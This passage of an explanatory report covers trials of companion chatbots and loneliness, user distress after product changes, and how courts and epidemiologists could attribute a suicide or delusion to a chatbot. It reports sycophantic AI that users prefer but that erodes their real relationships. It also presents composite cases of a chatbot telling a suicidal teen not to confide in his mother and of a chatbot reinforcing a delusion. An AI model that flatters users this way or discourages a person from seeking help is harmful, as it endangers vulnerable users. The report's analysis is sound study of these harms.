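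### The trials of 2026

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested flattery more directly in five studies with 3,075 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Over three weeks with a sycophantic AI, users became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When offered a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. A company that followed its users' preferences could therefore end up offering a chatbot that makes their real social interactions less satisfying.

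In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. People also met others in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, those who answered a follow-up survey were still less lonely than the one-day group.

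The OpenAI and MIT trial lacked this kind of comparison, but this one provides little evidence about companionship because only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, so a chatbot may reduce human contact even when people don't treat it as a friend.

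The participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned a much larger bonus. Fewer people in the one-day group finished the study (74.3%, compared with 85.9% of the others), but Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting for the difference. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who couldn't bear to be without it.

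| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers assigned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, first experiment | 227 analysed | 15 minutes | Companion, companion posing as a person, real person, YouTube or nothing | Loneliness fell about 7 points out of 100 after the companion or the person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, comparison of chatbots | 1,381 | 15 minutes | Caring companion, plain assistant or very limited chatbot | Falls of 8.7 and 2.1 points, and no fall |
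| De Freitas and colleagues, week-long trial | 676 finished | 7 days | Daily chat or questionnaire only | 5.9 points less lonely after each chat than before it |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 14 days | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Only the fellow student reduced loneliness, by about 9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days | No AI for 14 days or for one | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |
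| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,075 over five studies | Up to 3 weeks | Whether the AI was sycophantic | Less satisfaction with real social interactions |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539, of whom 981 finished | 28 days | Text or one of two voices; one of three conversation types | Differences of about 0.1 points or less |
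| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking; topic; memory | More attachment, no change in emotional or social health |

### How a chatbot can bring relief and dependence

A trial that finds relief and one that finds attachment can both be right, because they measure different things at different times. Suppose a man scores 40 out of 100 for loneliness every evening, drops to 34 after talking to his companion and is back at 40 the next day. A questionnaire straight after the chat would show relief, and one taken every morning would show no change. Meanwhile he is learning that the app brings relief, and after a month he may struggle to get through an evening without it. If he has also stopped phoning his sister, his evening score may rise to 44, even though the chat still lowers it by six points.

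The trials support parts of the idea that early relief leads to a lasting dependence that crowds out friends. De Freitas and colleagues found that the relief returned with each session, and Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew as the pleasure faded. Shi and colleagues argue that good experiences of AI support lead people to choose AI over humans the next time, and the trial of sycophantic AI also suggests this. But no trial covered here followed the same people through the whole sequence.

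Following people for longer would help, but it isn't enough by itself to show causation. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year without assigning anyone to use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) goes back to people about a year after a five-week trial in which 89 of them had used an assistant for emotional conversations. Guingrich and Graziano report that these users' attachment grew during the original trial but their dependency did not. The follow-up mainly examines which people develop problematic use, rather than whether the five weeks caused it. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not yet measured it as a causal effect across the population.

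### When the company changes the product

Companies sometimes change a companion chatbot for all users at once. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, because the users didn't choose the change and their moods didn't cause it. But there may be no unaffected group to compare them with, so another event in the same week could explain the result.

Replika changed its app suddenly in early 2023, around the time of the Italian order against it. It removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that mental health posts then rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on Replika's Reddit forum.

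Such a sudden jump is good evidence that the update upset people, since slow changes such as rising loneliness can't explain it. It is weaker evidence of how many were upset or how badly, because the figure counts posts. A few distressed people can write many posts, and contented users had less reason to visit the forum that week. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that Replika later restored some of the feature for paying users. That offers a further test, because if losing the feature caused the distress, such posts should have become rarer again among those who got it back.

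OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. After a backlash, it temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw developers' access that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Some users described feeling bereaved. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning," and compared the old model to a friend.

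Many others had different complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had built their work around GPT-4o and paying customers who objected to losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 8,500 were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company. Counting every angry post as a sign of emotional dependence would therefore greatly exaggerate how common it was.

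These studies looked at what people wrote, so they can't show how their health changed. OpenAI could learn more from its estimates of how many users show signs of crisis or heightened attachment in a given week. If GPT-4o was unusually harmful, those rates should have fallen among its heaviest users after the switch, compared with people who had rarely used it. The company would have to account for other safety changes it made around the same time.

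Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, which followed the family lawsuits, took full effect on 25 November 2025. It could be the most useful of these events to study because users just under 18 lost the chats while otherwise similar users who had just turned 18 kept them. Researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, school attendance and loneliness before and after the ban.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would have to account for teenagers who got around the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, young people still got in. Others may have moved to another chatbot. If a study found no difference between the two age groups, the reason might only be that many of the 17-year-olds never stopped using chatbots.

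### What grief shows about dependence

Grief at losing a companion chatbot shows that the user was attached to it, not that the relationship was harmful. People also grieve for a dog or for a friend who moves abroad. Dependence also involves struggling to cut back while other activities get crowded out, and grief alone shows neither. What happens later matters too. A woman who is miserable for a fortnight and then starts seeing her friends again is in a different situation from one who is still searching for a replacement six months later.

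Suddenly losing a companion chatbot may hurt a user even if her life later improves. A product can be bad for someone and still be painful to lose. Distress after a ban therefore doesn't prove that the ban was a mistake, but it is a reason to give people warning and help.

A user who feels no grief may still be dependent on a chatbot. Among the heaviest users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, dependence rose more steeply with non-personal conversations than with open-ended ones. Someone may come to need a chatbot for every decision without feeling affection for it.

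### The people and harms that trials miss

The people in these trials differ from those in the lawsuits. Nearly all were adults who had signed up for paid research. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and participants talked for about five minutes a day, compared with the average of two hours that Character.AI reports for its users. None of the month-long trials let people choose a romantic character. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly debriefs and a button for reporting harm, safeguards that a teenager alone with an app does not have.

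Average results can also hide a badly affected minority. If 2% of participants became seriously dependent and the rest were unaffected, the average would barely change. Phang and colleagues found that most heavy ChatGPT users outside the trial showed almost no emotional use, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Guingrich and Graziano examined vulnerable people separately and found that they reported no greater social impact than the others, but that group had only 31 members.

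No trial can test directly whether chatbots cause suicide or psychosis. It would be wrong to assign people to a chatbot to see whether they die or lose touch with reality, and researchers would have to step in as soon as someone seemed in danger.

Short trials with a few thousand people are unlikely to detect rare, severe harms. Suppose a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year, and a chatbot doubles that rate. Even if everyone in a four-week trial of 2,028 people used the chatbot, there would be about a 3% chance of even one case. To detect the doubling reliably, researchers would need to follow two groups of roughly 235,000 people each for a year.

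Experiments can test some of the steps that might lead to harm, such as whether agreement from a chatbot makes a person more certain of a false belief. Companies could go further by randomising which users get a new safeguard first. If OpenAI or Character.AI gave it to half of its users a month before the rest, the company could compare how often people in each half showed signs of crisis, without assigning anyone to a version it expected to be worse than the existing one. With hundreds of millions of users, a company such as OpenAI could detect effects on outcomes too rare for a university trial to measure.

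## Attributing a death or breakdown to a chatbot

The 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in California are few compared with ChatGPT's user base of about 1.2 billion people a week. To find out whether the chatbot raises users' risk of suicide or psychosis, researchers have to compare rates. Doctors and juries judging a single case also need evidence about the person involved.

### Deaths to expect if the chatbot had no effect

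The expected number is easy to calculate:

expected deaths per year = number of users × yearly suicide rate

The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At a rounded rate of 10 per 100,000, about 120,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 330 a day. Among Character.AI's 12 million monthly users, 1,200 would die by suicide each year. These estimates are rough because users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. An app with many young teenagers would probably have fewer deaths, since suicide is rarer at that age.

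The lawsuits don't show that ChatGPT is safe, even though 33 is very few compared with 120,000 deaths. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate by 1%, it would cause 1,200 extra deaths a year, and nobody counting lawsuits or news stories would notice. Newspapers could still print the same stories if it lowered the rate by 1%, which would mean 1,200 fewer deaths a year.

Someone who uses ChatGPT every evening will probably have used it on their last evening, whatever caused their death. The same applies to violence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* reports 667 murder-suicides in the United States in 2024, and notes that as more people use chatbots, future tragedies could involve people who had been talking to one. If a third of those killers had been regular users, about 220 of them would have left a chat history even if no chatbot had influenced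 them.

### How large a study would have to be

Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot die by suicide each year, and that using one really does raise the figure to 15. The relative risk (RR), which is the users' rate divided by the other group's, is then 1.5. If researchers follow two groups of equal size, the number of deaths they need to observe is approximately:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln RR)²

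The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the chatbot has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, so the researchers need about 190 deaths, with about 76 expected among non-users and 115 among users. At an average of 12.5 deaths per 100,000 across the two groups, that takes about 1.5 million person-years, such as 1.5 million people followed for one year. To detect a 20% increase, they would need about 945 deaths and 8.6 million person-years.

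The formula assumes that each group's rate stays constant, that one death doesn't make another more likely, and that the researchers find every death and know who used the chatbot. It also assumes that the groups would have had the same suicide rate without the chatbot.

OpenAI's users accumulate 1.5 million person-years in about half a day. Linking their accounts to death records and finding comparable people who don't use chatbots would be much harder. Suppose depressed people die by suicide at six times the rate of everyone else, and make up 25% of users but 10% of non-users. Users' suicide rate would then be 1.5 times that of non-users even if the chatbot had no effect, and a larger study would estimate this ratio more precisely without removing the bias.

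### From a relative risk to one person

Now suppose a study without such flaws finds 15 deaths per 100,000 among users and 10 among non-users. Ten of the 15 would apparently have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them seems to be five in 15, or a third. This is called the probability of causation:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The probability that an exposure caused a particular person's injury passes one half only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. Because civil juries decide what is more likely than not, some courts have treated a doubled risk as the threshold. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 decision about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination. The court wrote that a relative risk above two was enough to meet the plaintiff's burden of proof on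 causation. A federal appeals court has read Texas law as requiring a doubling, according to Tortini, though other courts have rejected the rule.

The threshold can produce odd results. At a relative risk of 1.5, the chatbot would cause 50 deaths a year for every million users, but no family could win on the statistics alone. At a relative risk of 2.1, every family could win that way, including the 48% whose relatives would apparently have died anyway.

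Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says experts commonly make the error of treating the excess share of cases as the probability of causation without qualification. He and another epidemiologist, James Robins, argued that this share can understate how often an exposure caused the harm. For example, a man who would have died in November might die in March of the same year because of something a chatbot wrote. A study that counts deaths by calendar year would record one death either way, so his case would not raise the relative risk.

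The formula also undercounts the deaths a chatbot causes if it prevents others. Suppose it prevents four of the 10 deaths that would have happened without it and causes nine new ones. The total is again 15, and the formula again gives a third, but the chatbot caused nine of the 15, or 60%. This could happen if Replika stopped some students' suicidal thoughts, as they reported, but harmed other users.

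Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) responds to the objection about timing by arguing that researchers can calculate separate relative risks for different periods after first exposure. In a large enough study, this method could detect the man's earlier death. But it would not reveal a death caused in the same month that another was prevented. The formula's result is therefore best read as a minimum when a study is free of bias. If confounding has inflated the relative risk, even that minimum may be too high.

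A death can also have several causes at once. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes causes as components that together are sufficient to produce an outcome. A boy's death might have required his depression, a break-up, a sleepless night and a chatbot's reply, so that he would have survived that night if any one of them had been absent. Each would then be a cause, and dividing the death into percentages that add up to 100 would make no sense. The same reply would produce a higher relative risk on an app where more users were depressed, because more of them would already have the other components.

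Techdirt's *Human Problems* calls AI "the latest technological scapegoat" and stresses that suicide is complex. That complexity is a good reason to doubt claims that a chatbot was the only cause, but it doesn't rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause.

### Signs borrowed from drug safety

Nobody appears to have published a relative risk of suicide or psychosis for chatbot users, so anyone judging a single case has to rely on its details. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. They ask whether the illness began after the first dose, got worse with larger doses, improved when the patient stopped the drug, and returned when the patient restarted it. They also ask what else could explain the illness. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, scores the answers to questions like these.

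The two cases below are composites of features that recur in reported cases. Owen, 17, has been depressed since the spring and starts using a chatbot for homework in September. By January he talks to it for three hours a night. His girlfriend leaves him in February, and he dies by suicide in March, an hour after the chatbot tells him that he doesn't need to tell his mother how bad things are.

Ruth, 41, is a bookkeeper with no history of psychosis. After two weeks of long nightly conversations with a chatbot, she comes to believe that her firm's accounts contain messages meant for her. Her husband takes away her laptop, and the belief fades. Six weeks later she goes back to the chatbot, and the belief returns.

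| Sign | Owen's death | Ruth's delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Depression came before the chatbot; death came soon after a harmful reply | The belief first appears in her chats in the second week |
| Dose | He used it more as he got worse | The belief was weaker after a weekend away and stronger after long nights |
| Improvement on stopping | He never stopped, and death can't be reversed | The belief faded within ten days |
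| Return on resuming | Nobody can observe this | The belief returned within four days |
| Other explanations | Depression and the break-up | Lost sleep the first time, but normal sleep the second |

By these signs, the chatbot is only a possible cause of Owen's death. His heavier use could have deepened his depression or resulted from it. He also used the chatbot every night, so his death would have followed a conversation whatever the cause.

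The log might provide better evidence. If Owen wrote at ten o'clock that he was about to wake his mother, then wrote after the chatbot's reply that he wouldn't, the reply probably changed his mind about a step that might have saved him. The drug-reaction signs don't include this kind of evidence, because a pill doesn't respond to a patient's plans.

Ruth's case is easier to test because she is alive and her delusion can fade and return, so doctors can compare her condition at different times. The fading alone is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the delusion, since she also started sleeping again and some psychotic episodes pass anyway. The return is stronger evidence, but only if she went back to the chatbot before the delusion began to return. She may have gone back because it was already returning.

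Her log could help show which happened. Suppose she opened with a question about a tax form, and the belief resurfaced only after the chatbot used its stored notes to bring up the hidden messages. That would suggest the chatbot revived it. If she opened by asking what the messages meant, the belief had probably returned first. Her doctors would also need to check for drugs, changes in medication and lost sleep, which complicated the relapse of Ms. A, the patient who thought she could talk to her dead brother. They couldn't ethically ask Ruth to resume the chats as a test, so they would get this evidence only if she resumed them on her own.

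The comparison with drugs is weakest on dose, because there is no reason to expect an hour of discussing recipes with a chatbot to have the same effect as an hour of being flattered by it. In Ruth's case, the number of replies that confirmed her belief would be a better measure of dose than the hours she spent online.

### What a jury has to decide

In a negligence case, a civil jury can find that a chatbot company caused harm even if the chatbot wasn't the only or main cause. *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires the company's conduct to be a "substantial factor", meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. The council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) adds that a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or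 event was also a substantial factor, so Owen's depression and break-up would not excuse a negligent company.

Conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. So Owen's parents would have to persuade jurors that he would probably not have died as he did if the company had acted with reasonable care. Massachusetts has dropped the substantial factor test as "unnecessarily confusing", according to the opinion reproduced in MCLE's *Doull v Foster* (2021). In most cases, jurors there now decide whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. More than one cause can pass that test too.

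California makes causation easier to prove for cancers linked to asbestos. A plaintiff can use expert testimony that the exposure was a substantial factor in the person's *risk* of cancer, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025). Under a similar rule for chatbots, Owen's parents would not have to show what he would have done after a better reply, but no court appears to have adopted one.

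### Suicide as an intervening act

Many older courts treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which broke the causal link to anyone else's negligence. The trial instruction quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978) allowed liability if the defendant's negligence had produced an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could control it.

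*Tortious Inducement to Suicide*, a law review article, objects that rules of this kind made it almost impossible to recover damages unless the person had lost all bodily control. *Suicide Cases in Civil Law* (McClung, 1990) reports that courts had shifted towards asking whether the negligence had caused an abnormal mental state, but had given psychiatrists no clear guidelines for their testimony. Owen's chats show why the older test is hard to apply. A boy who discusses his death calmly for weeks may seem in control even though an illness is shaping what he wants.

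Courts also consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the death. The Tennessee Supreme Court ruled for a man whose guest had died by suicide in his home, because the evidence didn't show that her death was reasonably foreseeable. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, a California appeal court upheld a verdict against a facility whose psychologist had judged a man not suicidal shortly before his death. Jurors had found the facility 65% negligent and the man 35%.

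A chatbot company seems closer to the facility than to the Tennessee host when a user has repeatedly written that he wants to die, especially if the company's software flagged the messages. But the facility was responsible for observing the man, whereas a court would have to decide what duty a chatbot company owes its users.

Violence against other people may be harder to foresee than suicide. For cases of such violence, at least, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) goes too far in arguing that AI companies can no longer win by saying they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

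### What experts may tell the jury

In California, a judge decides whether an expert's reasoning is sound enough for jurors to hear. In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court applied that standard to 11 experts in lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming young users. She wrote in *Social Media Cases* (2025) that an expert on general causation doesn't have to show that the product is the only possible cause of a harm. A different expert can then examine the plaintiff's history. Kuhl let 10 of the 11 testify, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025), although many of the studies they used had found only correlations.

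Kuhl relied on *Garner*, a 2024 appeal over a railway worker who died of lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded an expert because no study linked the exhaust to that cancer. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" shouldn't be barred from court just because the research is unfinished. The expert had estimated fewer than 4,000 extra cancers per million people with the worker's exposure, far short of doubling the ordinary risk.

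In *Onglyza*, a 2023 case about diabetes drugs, an expert relied on one trial to conclude that the drugs cause heart failure, though he admitted that the trial's finding could have been due to chance. He also left out human studies that had found no such link. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

An expert who claimed that chatbots cause suicide based only on one month-long trial of attachment would probably be treated the same way. An expert who combined trials, chat logs and clinical cases, and addressed the studies that found no harm, would have a better chance under *Garner*. Such experts often use the Bradford Hill factors, nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including its strength, its consistency across studies, timing, dose and experimental evidence.

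An expert testifying about a particular case doesn't always have to rule out every other possible cause. In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals*, a bladder cancer case, a California appeal court held that the trial judge was wrong to require this when there was no substantial evidence that other causes might be relevant (Justia). This ruling would help Owen's parents less, because there is good evidence that he was depressed.

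### The social media verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's negligence had harmed K.G.M., a young woman who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Google had tried to end the case before trial, arguing that she couldn't prove causation. Judge Kuhl agreed in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" but left them to the jury. K.G.M. had testified that features such as YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert was prepared to testify that such features can cause the kinds of harm she alleged.

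Waughn (2026), in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims*, explains that K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed the design of the apps, not the posts and videos she saw. The companies could be liable even if K.G.M.'s own circumstances had caused some of her injuries. Internal company research helped her lawyers argue that Meta knew of the dangers to young users.

According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. They also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way. None of the seven questions about Meta required jurors to estimate a relative risk or a probability of causation.

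Ten of the 12 jurors sided with K.G.M., her lawyers told MLex. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Kuhl found ample evidence for the verdict and refused to overturn it, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026).

The verdict shows that jurors can find that a product caused harm even when millions of other people use it without obvious injury. But K.G.M. could tell the jurors herself what had kept her on the apps, and they didn't have to decide whether a suicide had broken the causal link. Owen's parents would have neither advantage, but they would have the chatbot's exact words and could argue, as Kentucky does, that these are the company's own output.

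Families who sue over chatbots can also expect defendants to investigate painful parts of their lives. In April 2026 Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes, including sexual assault, from the social media cases, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Such evidence can be relevant even when another cause would not excuse the company, because jurors must still decide whether the product contributed at all.

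In a later trial, two teenagers blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Snap settled with them in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and TikTok also settled, so the jury never ruled on what had caused the teenagers' illnesses.
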